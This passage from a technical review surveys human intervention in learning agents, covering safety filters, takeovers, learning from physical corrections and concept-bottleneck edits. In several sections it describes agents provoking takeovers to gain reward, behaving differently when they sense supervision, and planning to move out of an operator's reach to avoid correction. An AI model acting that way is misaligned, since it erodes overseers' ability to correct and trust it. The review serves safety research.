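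Another method, RLIF, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). It does not need the person's corrections to be nearly optimal, whereas the scaled cost depends on the quality of the human action it uses for comparison.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) warns of a further problem with robots that are rewarded for completing a task. When a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the success can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier mistakes. TORL-VLA, described in the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), does not credit the policy's earlier actions for success after a takeover. This removes the gain from provoking a takeover without adding a penalty. But if the software assigns zero value to everything after a takeover, the agent again does better to stop before the roundabout and earn 2.

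### Automatic safety filters

A safety filter overrides an agent automatically, checking each action the agent proposes and replacing those that could lead to a failure. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that an agent trained with such a filter may grow dependent on it and perform badly without it.

They tested this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Their filter uses a model of the drone to look 20 steps ahead. If the proposed thrust leaves no safe way to continue, the filter makes the smallest change that does. During training, the drone's reward was

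reward for staying near the path − w · ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

where the weight w sets the price of a correction. The team trained each version five times and measured its score, out of a maximum of 250, with and without the filter.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
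| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The drone with the best score under the filter could hardly follow the path without it. Raising w from 1 to 10 lowered the score with the filter by only 3.4 points and restored the average score without it. The results without the filter still varied much more, with a standard deviation of 50 points compared with 14. Drones from every version also broke the safety limits when they flew without the filter. Breaking the limits partly explains the 222.1 in the first row, because the limits cut off the outer edges of the path and a drone that crossed them could follow it more closely.

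An agent can come to depend on a safety filter because the filter may turn many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action. All of them then earn the same reward, so nothing teaches the agent to propose the safe action itself. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) calls this action aliasing. In its hardest training setting, with three agents and four obstacles, agents trained with one standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter, and those trained with another collided in 8.0%. When the researchers also trained the policy to reproduce the filtered actions, there were no collisions in that setting. With 16 agents, which the policy had not trained for, collisions occurred in 2% to 13% of episodes.

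A proof from 2025 may seem to contradict the warning about dependence. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show that training with a filter need not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. The filter must be perfect, meaning that it replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone. If the agent comes within ε of the best possible result in the filtered world, then

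value of the agent with its filter ≥ value of the best safe policy − ε

A perfect filter does not change the best safe policy, so the agent can still learn it. Every policy that runs through the filter is safe, so none can do better than the best safe one. The proof also assumes that training starts from safe situations and that the rules of the environment stay fixed.

Both results can hold because the theorem covers the agent and its filter together and places no limit on what the agent proposes. A robot arm that always drives at full speed towards a child's hand, and leaves the filter to stop it, can score as well as one that stops by itself. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with a simulated car, a filter that checked each action by simulating what would follow prevented every violation during training. The car performed at least as well as cars trained by two methods without a filter.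 A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods did.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to competition. They trained four-legged robots for a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Each robot trained with a safety filter and kept it during games. Robots trained this way won 76.5% of their simulated games against policies trained by other methods.

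Adding the filter to those other policies only at deployment was much less useful. It raised their share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second version of the game with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter at deployment cut the strongest rival policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to replace.

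A designer can therefore get good performance by using the same filter in training and deployment, but this doesn't make the policy independent of the filter. Wu and colleagues tested their policy only with its filter, so we don't know how well it performs without it.

### A filter that stays and a person who leaves

Reliance on a filter matters little as long as the filter keeps working. The policy and the filter then work as one system, and nobody needs the policy to act alone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept reliance under this condition and advise against removing the filter, even from drones that were penalized for corrections during training.

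Keeping the filter switched on is not always enough, though. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter depends on its assumptions and becomes imperfect outside the conditions its designers planned for. A policy that has always left safety to the filter may then have no safe habits of its own. Wu and colleagues' filtered robots broke a safety rule in 10% of the games in the first version, even under the conditions they trained for.

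A person is a much less constant safeguard. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, note that even experts can take dangerous actions when distracted or tired after a long session. Their software compares the person's action with that of a traffic model and executes whichever it estimates to be better, so the car does not depend entirely on the person's condition.

People who supervise software agents also become less thorough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that its code was correct if it passed its tests.

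An agent that provokes takeovers adds to the strain by using up attention the operator needs for real emergencies. It also weakens the operator's authority, because the operator should decide when to step in, and an agent that heads for the edge of the road forces them to.

### Measured reductions in human help

Some training methods reduce how much help robots receive. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested a system that calls a person only when it detects a likely failure. It compares the robot's internal signals with those from successful human demonstrations and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The robot then returns to an earlier position, and a person restores the scene if necessary and guides the robot through the difficult part. The team later retrains the policy on these corrections.

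Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches all the time and retraining gives extra weight to that person's corrections. The four tasks were pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. After two rounds of retraining, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. Success rates rose by an average of 25.9% with ARMADA, more than four times the gain with Sirius.

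ARMADA started with more human intervention than Sirius, so it had more room to reduce it. Its detector was nearly 95% accurate on average but sometimes triggered late, and people still had to reset scenes by hand. In *EXPO-FT*, a study of fine-tuning vision-language-action models (VLAs), human interventions fell to zero as the robot learned its task.

The intervention rate is informative only alongside how often the agent succeeds without help, because the rate can fall without the agent becoming independent. For example, an operator has no reason to intervene when a self-driving car stays parked, and a tired operator intervenes less even if the car drives no better.

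### Testing with the operator withdrawn

Testers can check for dependence directly by running the same agent on the same tasks with the operator present, absent and slow to respond, and recording its success and the number of overrides in each case.

A good operator improves the results of almost any agent, so testers need to compare the first two conditions with a third, an agent that trained without overrides. In the drone experiment, the drone trained at w = 1 scored 31.2 when tested without the filter, while the drone trained with no filter scored 222.1. The task was therefore possible without a filter, and the first drone's low score reflects how it had trained.

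Testing with a slow operator is more realistic than testing with an absent one, since people usually lose concentration before they leave. Testers could delay every takeover by half a second, then by one second, then by two. The cars that people steered in HAIM-DRL's simulator had a top speed of 40 km/h, at which a car travels about 11 metres for each second of delay. Longer delays should have little effect on an agent that drives well by itself, but should make one that relies on a rescue at the edge of the road perform much worse.

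In the easy-road example, suppose that a trip earns nothing if the expert reacts too late. Without a penalty for takeovers, provoking a rescue earns on average 10 times the probability that the expert arrives in time. This is more than the 7 that the agent earns by driving itself only if that probability is above 70%, so an agent trained with a less reliable expert would have no reason to provoke takeovers. Designers could therefore withhold some overrides during training, but only in a simulator, because some of the cars would crash.

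The number of overrides matters because an agent may be able to tell whether someone is supervising it. It could then drive properly when alone but still provoke takeovers when an operator is present, and a test without the operator would miss this. Testers who use a simulated operator also need to model when people intervene. *Q-OIL* warns that simulated operators that react only to the current situation and action represent people poorly and can lead to invalid conclusions.

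Li and colleagues tested their cars with the operator absent, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their drones with and without the filter. Neither team reports a test with delayed overrides. A model that asks people to correct its concepts could also be tested with operators who answer promptly, answer late or don't answer, and with an operator who answers promptly but is sometimes wrong.

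## Corrections that change the agent's estimate of its goal

A robot arm that returns to its planned path after a push has learned nothing from it. Its software could instead treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong and revise its estimate of the goal. The user makes the same movement in both cases, but in the second it changes the arm's goal estimate as well as overriding its motion.

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that a robot should revise its estimate of its goal because people are bad at writing down what they want. On this view, a robot should never take its objective as given, but should estimate what the person wants from what the person does, including demonstrations, physical corrections and orders.

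### Two pushes towards the cup

Suppose that the gripper is midway between the cup and the bowl, which stand 20 cm apart, and that the software gives the bowl a probability of 84%. The user pushes towards the cup. The software's model of the user gives such a push a probability of 60% if they want the cup and 10% if they want the bowl, since people sometimes slip. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood:

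cup: 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096

bowl: 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.084

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.18, gives a probability of 53% for the cup and 47% for the bowl. A second push of the same kind raises the cup's probability to 87%, and the arm then continues to the cup after the user lets go.

The likelihoods usually come from a formula. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, use a common one for an arm that has to infer where to put a cup:

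likelihood of a push if the goal is g ≈ exp(β · [Q_g(push) − Q_g(best push)])

Here Q_g is minus the squared distance to the goal after the push, and β sets how accurate the software takes people's pushes to be, from random at β = 0 to exact at very high values.

Under the formula, some pushes are much more informative than others. The table uses the same β as the example, which makes the example's push six times as likely if the user wants the cup. It compares that push with two others made from the arm's starting point, 55 cm in front of the bowl, and leaves out the small distance the arm moves between pushes.

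| Push | Probability of the cup after one push | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cup, from midway | 53% | 87% |
| Straight towards the cup, from the start | 20% | 26% |
| Sideways, from the bowl's side to the cup's, from the start | 45% | 78% |

From the arm's starting position, the cup and the bowl are in nearly the same direction, so a push straight towards the cup hardly changes the agent's estimate of its goal. A user who knows this can exaggerate the correction by pushing sideways, but others will push straight at the cup and wonder why the arm keeps drifting towards the bowl.

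The calculation also treats every push as evidence about the goal. If the user pushes the arm aside to protect a child's hand, the probabilities shift just as much, and the arm may move toward the cup even though the user still wants the bowl. An operator therefore needs a way to mark an override as temporary, such as a button to hold down while pushing.

### From a push to new reward weights

Often the arm has the right destination but moves there in the wrong way. It may carry a cup of tea too high above the table, for example. Losey and colleagues handle this case by changing θ, the feature weights in the robot's reward. Their software first estimates the path the person would have preferred by bending the planned path in the direction of the push:

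preferred path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U contains the force of the push at the moment it happens and zeros at all other moments. The matrix A spreads the push over the neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly while its two ends stay fixed, and μ sets how far it bends. The software then compares the features of the two paths:

new θ = old θ + η · [Φ(preferred path) − Φ(planned path)]

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and η is a learning rate. If a feature's total is higher on the preferred path, its weight rises. The software then plans a new path with the new weights.

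Suppose the user pushes the arm down, which raises closeness to the table from 0.3 to 0.5 but also tilts the cup, reducing uprightness from 0.9 to 0.8. With η = 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2, as intended, but the weight on uprightness falls by 0.1, so the arm will do less to avoid spilling the tea. Losey and colleagues' second version changes only the weight of the feature that changed most, so the weight on uprightness would stay the same.

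In a simulation where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, a robot that only kept the bent path took more pushes and more effort to correct than one that learned new weights, because each push repaired only the nearby part of the path. New weights also apply to situations the person has not corrected yet, so a robot that learns to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next.

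Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm carried a cup at an angle that would spill it, too high above the table, or over a laptop. Each person corrected the arm both when it learned from corrections and when it didn't. With learning, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the arm's movement came closer to the desired one. These differences were large and statistically significant (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, people rated the arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without.

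The researchers chose the desired movement themselves, and in each task the robot had only one wrong weight, for a feature already in its software. The study therefore shows that the method works when the software can represent the mistake.

In a second study, with twelve people, changing one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, it also produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it disturbed the angle weight less but learned the height weight less well. Neither version significantly reduced the time or force people needed.

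Learning did not make the arm more predictable in the first study. One participant had the impression that pushing it hard enough sometimes switched it into another mode. People do not know when to stop pushing if they cannot see what the software has inferred.

Mullen and colleagues used a headset that displayed a robot arm's likely goals, with more probable goals drawn more vividly, and a wristband that buzzed to request guidance when those goals called for very different movements. Ten people taught the arm while playing a distracting game. With both devices, they spent less time steering and taught the arm more efficiently than with either device alone or with a display on the game's screen.

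### What several pushes and their timing reveal

Multiplying likelihoods push by push treats each push as independent, which can produce a wrong estimate of what the person wants. In the main experiment of *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and people could push only one arm at a time. To redirect the bag without ruining it, they had to move one arm, squeezing or stretching the bag a little, and then move the other to restore its shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

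The paper's method scores a possible objective θ on all K pushes together:

score(θ) = Σ ρ^(K−k) · R(path after push k, θ) − c · Σ ‖push k‖²

R is the reward of a path under θ, ρ reduces the influence of earlier pushes, and c is the penalty for effort. The software compares this score with the best score that K pushes could have achieved under the same θ. An objective becomes unlikely if someone who held it could have done much better, or achieved the same result with less pushing.

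Nine people each corrected the arms five times, and the software had to pick the right objective out of three. It succeeded in 82% of cases when it considered the whole sequence of corrections, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated the corrections as independent. The method's weakness is that it has to calculate the best possible scores in advance for a list of candidate objectives.

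When a person intervenes also gives evidence about the goal. A user who wants the bowl has little reason to interrupt an arm that is moving smoothly towards it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied this with 3,585 recorded corrections by 120 people, who watched an arm put shaped blocks into matching holes. They trained a network to predict when a person would intervene if a given hole were the goal. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actual moment of intervention, raising the probability of holes that made that moment likely.

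Adding timing to where the person gripped the arm and which way they first moved it helped the software guess the goal at the start of a correction, but only when the researchers left out interventions in the last tenth of the movement. With those included, adding timing made the guess worse. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, since people usually released the arm close to the right hole. The benefit is therefore an earlier guess, which could save the user part of the push. Wang and colleagues tested this only on recorded data.

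Their results also cast some doubt on the usual model of the user. A network that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one that used only path efficiency, which many models of corrections rely on. In earlier work, the same researchers found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. An early push may therefore reflect high expectations of the robot as well as a wrong goal.

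### Pushes the software cannot explain

The main objection to learning from corrections is that the operator may care about something the software does not represent. Suppose the user wants a spoon, but the software represents only the cup and the bowl as possible goals. Each push towards the spoon is improbable under both goals, say 2% for the cup and 1% for the bowl. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these probabilities, so each push doubles the odds of the cup. The cup's probability rises from 16% to 75% after four pushes and 92% after six. The software therefore assigns a high probability to a goal that explains the pushes poorly. Tracking uncertainty does not prevent this, because the software considers only two goals and both are wrong.

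Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, argue that the software should also estimate whether any of its hypotheses fits. Their method uses β, a number representing how accurately a person pushes the robot. Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs estimates it from the person's behaviour. If β is low under every hypothesis, they take this as a sign that the software lacks the right one.

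Their method for physical corrections asks how efficiently the person pushed. The software works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push u did, and calculates

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the price of effort. Suppose an arm has seven joints, λ is 1 and the user's push has a size of 1. If the user pushes almost straight down and a push of 0.9 would have lowered the arm as much, β is about 18. If the user twists the gripper to straighten the cup and happens to lower the arm a little, a downward push of 0.25 might have done the same, and β is only about 4. The twist was an inefficient way to lower the arm, so lowering it was probably not the aim.

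The software then scales its learning:

new θ = old θ + η · w · [Φ(preferred path) − Φ(planned path)]

The factor w is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. At w = 1 the update is Losey and colleagues' rule, and at w = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. The researchers related β to w using recorded pushes for which they knew the intended correction.

Twelve people tested the method. When their corrections concerned a feature missing from the software, the robot's movements stayed significantly closer to the desired ones with scaled learning than with full learning (p = 0.001). When the software had the right feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with scaled learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot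 that ignores a push its features can't account for still does not do what the person asked.

The method can also miss the problem. In a related test, people guided an arm by hand to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a feature the software lacked. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature the software did have, and it inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this error becomes more likely as software gains more hypotheses, since one of them will nearly always fit a single push. The opposite error also occurs. When asked to keep the cup near the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the software's definition called for lowering it immediately, so it rated a single good demonstration as clumsy.

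The robot's response to a push it cannot explain matters as much as detecting such a push. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, while an assistive robot could dismiss the correction. Dismissal is a poor default when the operator is entitled to change what the arm does, because it protects the other weights but returns the arm to the behaviour the operator has just rejected. Stopping to report that no known goal fits the push would protect the weights just as well, and would tell the operator that more pushing won't help.

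### Memory during a takeover

Many agents also have a memory, which a takeover can corrupt. Suppose the user takes full control and moves the arm from the bowl to the cup. If the memory records the movements the agent proposed, it shows the agent approaching the bowl while the camera shows the cup. If the software instead stops updating the memory during the takeover, the agent resumes as though it were still at the bowl.

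*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in DeepMind agents that carried out spoken-style written requests in a simulated house. One person gave the instructions, and a second watched from the agent's viewpoint and took control when it failed. During a takeover, the software blocked the agent's own movements and words. It fed the person's actions to the agent as if they were the agent's previous actions, to keep its internal representation consistent, so the agent's memory matched what had happened in the house when the person handed back control.

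This choice probably suits agents trained by imitation, as these were, because they learned from records of people acting competently. It also follows the same principle as recording the executed action in a learning log. But the paper does not compare it with other ways of handling memory. A drawback is that an agent whose memory contains the rescue as its own work has no direct sign that anyone corrected it, so it may carry on well from the new position and still make the same mistake at the next shelf.

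A designer could avoid this by giving the agent both the executed action and a label for who chose it. Abramson and colleagues recorded who was in control at each moment, but they describe using the label to find difficult test cases, not as an input to the agent. Their agents learned from takeovers later. People watched recordings, including some with takeovers, and marked moments of progress and error. A second network learned to predict these judgements and supplied the reward for further training.

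### Ignoring overrides or learning from them

An agent that ignores overrides, such as a Q-learning agent, has no motive to avoid them, but it repeats its mistake. An agent that learns from overrides can stop making the mistake, but depending on what it learns, it may also gain a motive to avoid the operator. An ordinary Sarsa agent may learn to avoid the interruption, whereas Losey and colleagues' robot learns that its reward weights were wrong, so it changes the movement that led a person to push it.

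Dragan reports that treating orders as information about the desired reward gives a robot a provable incentive to accept oversight. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, and in both cases the incentive disappears once the robot is certain of that reward.

Planning can bring back the motive to avoid correction. Losey and colleagues' full mathematical problem is too slow to solve during a task, but a robot that solved it exactly would take the person's predicted pushes into account. Since the reward penalizes the person's effort, the robot could earn more reward by doing the task properly, so that nobody needed to push, but also by carrying the cup where nobody could reach the arm.

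The version that Losey and colleagues ran avoids this by using the same simplification as hindsight optimization and planning as if nobody will push again. Pushes still change the weights, but the robot doesn't plan around future ones, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke them. The simplification also keeps the arm from moving just to gather information. Mullen and colleagues' wristband partly makes up for this loss by letting the software ask for guidance without altering the arm's movements.

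A designer can therefore combine the two approaches by keeping three processes separate. The learning log records the executed action, the push updates the estimate of the goal, and the planner uses the new estimate without predicting further pushes. With scaled learning, a push that the software cannot explain changes the estimate less. The arm then returns to the bowl, as the Q-learning agent does, unless it stops and asks.

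The user studies of physical corrections do not test whether this combination removes the motive to avoid correction, because none of their robots could learn to block or dodge a push. A simulated arm that could move out of the user's reach for a small penalty, like the agents that could disable their off switch, would test this directly.

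## Agents built around concepts a person can reset

A push on a robot arm is only evidence of what the user wants, and the software can interpret it wrongly. An operator can intervene more precisely on an agent with a concept bottleneck, because its decisions pass through named variables that the operator can set directly. Whether the agent then acts better depends on how it learned to use those variables.

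### The key and the door

In a simple game, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk through it. It chooses each action using two networks in sequence. The first, the concept encoder, takes the screen image and outputs a probability for each of two concepts, "holding the key" and "door open". The second, the policy, receives only these two probabilities. It has learned to fetch the key if the agent has no key and the door is shut, to unlock the door if the agent has the key, and to walk through if the door is open.

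Suppose the agent already has the key, but the encoder gives "holding the key" a probability of 20% and "door open" 10%. The policy sends the agent back to look for the key. The operator notices the error and sets "holding the key" to 100%, and the policy recomputes its choice and unlocks the door. The edit changes neither network, so the encoder may repeat its mistake on the next frame unless the software holds the corrected value. Someone then has to release that value when the agent puts the key down.

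To train the two networks together, developers need examples labelled with the true concepts. They usually minimize

total loss = task loss + λ · concept loss

The concept loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the true value) over the concepts. Here the key contributes 1.61 and the door 0.11, so the concept loss is 0.86. If the policy gives the right action a probability of 30%, the task loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. With λ = 5, the total loss is 1.20 + 5 × 0.86 = 5.5. Most of that comes from the concepts, so training mainly changes the encoder. With λ = 0, the loss does not train a variable to match its name, so the operator would be editing a number without knowing what it represents.

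### Robots playing tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) built concept policies for teams of robots. Two defenders had to tag two attackers before either attacker reached a goal. The concepts were whether an opponent was in tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and each opponent's orientation and position. Reinforcement learning has no correct action to compare with, so training maximizes the policy-gradient objective minus the concept loss.

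In simulation, changing the concepts changed the agents' behaviour. Setting "in range" to yes made a defender much more likely to attempt a tag, and setting the strategy to "left" sent the defenders left.

The researchers then moved the policy to real robots, which handled differently from the simulated ones. A program with access to the true state of the game corrected the concepts at every time step.

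| Concepts corrected | Games won by the defenders, real robots |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Range, strategy and target | 20% |
| All except strategy | 60% |
| Orientation and position | 80% |
| All | 95% |

Correcting everything helped greatly, but correcting four kinds of concept did worse than correcting two. With only about 20 games per policy, the gap between 60% and 80% could be chance. Zabounidis and colleagues think it arose partly because correcting range and target made the encoder's strategy predictions worse.

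A second version had fewer named concepts and a residual channel, which passes unnamed numbers from the first stage to the second alongside the concepts. On the real robots, its win rate fell from 10% to zero with corrections. Orientation and position were not among its named concepts, so nobody could correct them.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents called SCoBots on nine Atari games. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen, then computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and then chooses an action with a decision tree that a person can read. The agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks, or better.

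In Pong, a player has to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The decision tree showed that the agent largely ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle. This worked because the game moves that paddle along with the ball, and their heights correlate at more than 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep agents failed in the same way, although maps of which pixels influenced their actions had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

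Delfosse and colleagues repaired the strategy by removing the opponent from the objects the agent could use. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. The repair changed the agent's design rather than editing its state at run time. Even an accurate correction by an operator to the ball's position in the faulty agent would probably have changed very little. The tests also relied on near-perfect object detection, because the software read the objects from the game's memory.

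Operators can use edits to look for such neglect. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) overwrote agents' beliefs about their teammates. Performance fell if the agents were really coordinating, which distinguished them from agents that acted independently.

### Why correct edits can do harm

In ordinary training, the second network never receives an edited concept. It learns to work with the encoder's typical output, including its typical mistakes, and training does not reward it for doing better when someone supplies the correct concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Learning to Receive Help*, and their results illustrate it. In one task, a model had to judge whether twelve handwritten digits added up to at least 30. One standard type of concept model scored 86.1 without help, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.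 Correct edits to a quarter of the digits lowered its score to 79.9, and with correct edits to all of them it still scored only 81.9.

Correcting only one of two mistakes can also do harm. Suppose the agent is holding the key and the door is shut, but the encoder marks the key as missing and the door as open. The agent walks towards the door, which happens to be the right direction. The operator then corrects "door open" to no. With the door now marked as shut and the key still marked as missing, the agent turns round and walks away. It heads back only after the operator corrects the key concept too.

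*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often editing concepts fixes or spoils a model's answers. It used a standard set of bird photographs, raising every concept that the labels marked as present but leaving wrongly detected concepts alone. The edits fixed 60.67% of the model's wrong answers and changed 9.92% of its right ones, which means roughly 830 photographs were fixed and 440 spoiled. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. An operator could avoid the losses by editing only when the answer was wrong, but someone who already knew which answers were wrong would hardly need the concepts.

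### Training with simulated corrections

The simplest remedy is to include edits in training. RandInt does this by replacing randomly chosen concepts with their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that RandInt penalizes a wrong answer equally however many concepts have been corrected, so training does not specifically push the model to improve with more corrections. They also note that it corrects every concept with equal probability, whereas a sensible operator would start with the most useful ones.

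Their own method, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no". The second network receives a mixture:

concept = p · (yes list) + (1 − p) · (no list)

Here p is the encoder's probability for the concept, and an edit sets it to 1 or 0. In each training step, the software corrects a random quarter of the concepts on average, then makes up to six further corrections chosen by a third network. The total loss has three parts:

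total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ · question loss + λ₂ · concept loss

The prediction loss takes a weighted average of the model's error before and after the further corrections. After T corrections, the later error counts 1.1ᵀ times as much as the earlier one, or 1.77 times after six. The question loss penalizes the third network unless it picks the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the right answer. The software can identify that concept during training because it has the true answers. After training, an operator can use the third network to choose which concept to check next.

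The table shows results for identifying 200 kinds of birds. The concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour, and the corrections are always right.

| Groups corrected | Standard joint training | RandInt | IntCEM, random questions | IntCEM, learned questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 25% | 83.2% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
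| All | 96.4% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With seven groups corrected, the training method added about 4 points over RandInt, and choosing the questions well added nearly 6 more. An existing rule for choosing questions did just as well with IntCEM (94.7%) but took longer to compute. IntCEM's advantage over RandInt was much smaller when the researchers withheld three quarters of the concept groups from training. With a quarter of the remaining groups corrected at random, IntCEM reached 78.3% and RandInt 77.8%.

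The method took about 60% longer than RandInt for each pass through the training data. Raising λ₁ lowered the model's accuracy when no one corrected its concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to depend on corrections. The new losses also worked poorly in models that represent each concept by a single number. Overwriting that number blocks the training signal from reaching the encoder, whereas choosing between two lists does not.

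In all these tasks, the model gives a single answer about an image. An agent acts repeatedly, and each edited action changes what it sees next, as the robots playing tag showed. IntCEM's results make it plausible that simulated corrections would help such agents, but the experiments did not test this.

### Which concepts are worth resetting

An operator has time for only a few edits, so the agent's concepts should be ones that matter to its decisions. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, call a concept decision-relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that require different actions. They measure how much two situations s and s′ differ by

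D(s, s′) = the largest difference |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| for any action a

where Q is the value function. In front of a shut door, trying to unlock it may be worth 10 with the key and 0 without it, so D is 10 and the agent needs the concept "holding the key". If two situations differ only in the colour of the wall, D is 0 and the agent can do without a concept for colour.

The algorithm searches for a small set of concepts that distinguishes every pair of very different situations. If ε is the largest D among the pairs the agent cannot tell apart, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best possible policy. This guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of 20, twice the total an agent could earn at a reward of 1 per step.

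Raman and colleagues then let a simulated user correct a random half of the concepts. After the corrections, agents using their method of selecting concepts earned 87% more reward in MiniGrid, a game with a key and a door, than agents using the best of three other methods. The advantage was 40% in CartPole, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. All the agents compared had received corrections, so these figures do not measure how much the corrections themselves helped. The researchers deliberately undertrained the agents to make them need help, so the benefit may be smaller in well-trained agents.

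Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tested whether concepts control an agent's actions. The software sorted positions in a small version of the board game Go into 64 groups and trained a policy that received only the group number. For each of 500 positions, Pravetz then replaced the group number with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials.

In the other 765 trials, the move stayed the same. This does not mean that the policy bypassed the edit, because its only other information about the board was which moves were legal. Two groups can lead to the same move, and Pravetz suggests that some positions leave few sensible options. The trials in which the move changed also show less than they seem to. The replacement groups were alternatives, not corrections, so no move counted as the intended one. The experiment shows that the policy uses its concepts, but not that an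 operator could steer it with them.

An operator would also struggle to read these concepts, because the groups have no names and re-sorting the same data from a different random start produces noticeably different groups. The most common concepts are not necessarily the most important. When Pravetz replaced the agent's moves with random ones in the most common group, which covered 33% of positions, the agent's win rate fell from 100% to 90.6%. Doing the same in a group that covered only 15.4% of positions cut the win rate to 51.8%. In the video game Breakout, the method failed completely because its groups did not capture the ball's speed and direction.

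### Undeclared information

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which means that a concept variable carries information its name does not declare. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as surplus accuracy:

leakage = the model's accuracy − the best accuracy possible from the true concepts

with negative results counted as zero. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and a model reaches 88%, the extra 8 points must have come from somewhere else.

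Suppose the game with the key and the door also has pools of lava, but the agent has no concept for them. During training, the encoder may learn to give "door open" a probability of 95% when the way is clear and 75% when there is lava in front of the door. The policy learns to go around the lava when the value is 75%. If an operator sees 75%, knows that the door is open, and correctly sets the value to 100%, the edit removes the information about the lava and the agent walks into it.

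If the warning is in a residual channel, editing the named concepts doesn't change it. The agent then still avoids the lava, but the operator also can't fix mistakes in that channel by editing concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models whose decisions depend more on the named concepts respond more strongly to edits, with larger gains from correct edits and larger losses from incorrect ones.

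One way to remove the leakage is to add penalties that limit how much information the concept variables carry, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. In the paper's tests, the accuracy of models with these penalties rose steadily as each group of concepts was corrected. Developers can also force every concept to be exactly 0 or 1, but in the same tests such models started with far lower accuracy and improved more slowly over the first few corrections.

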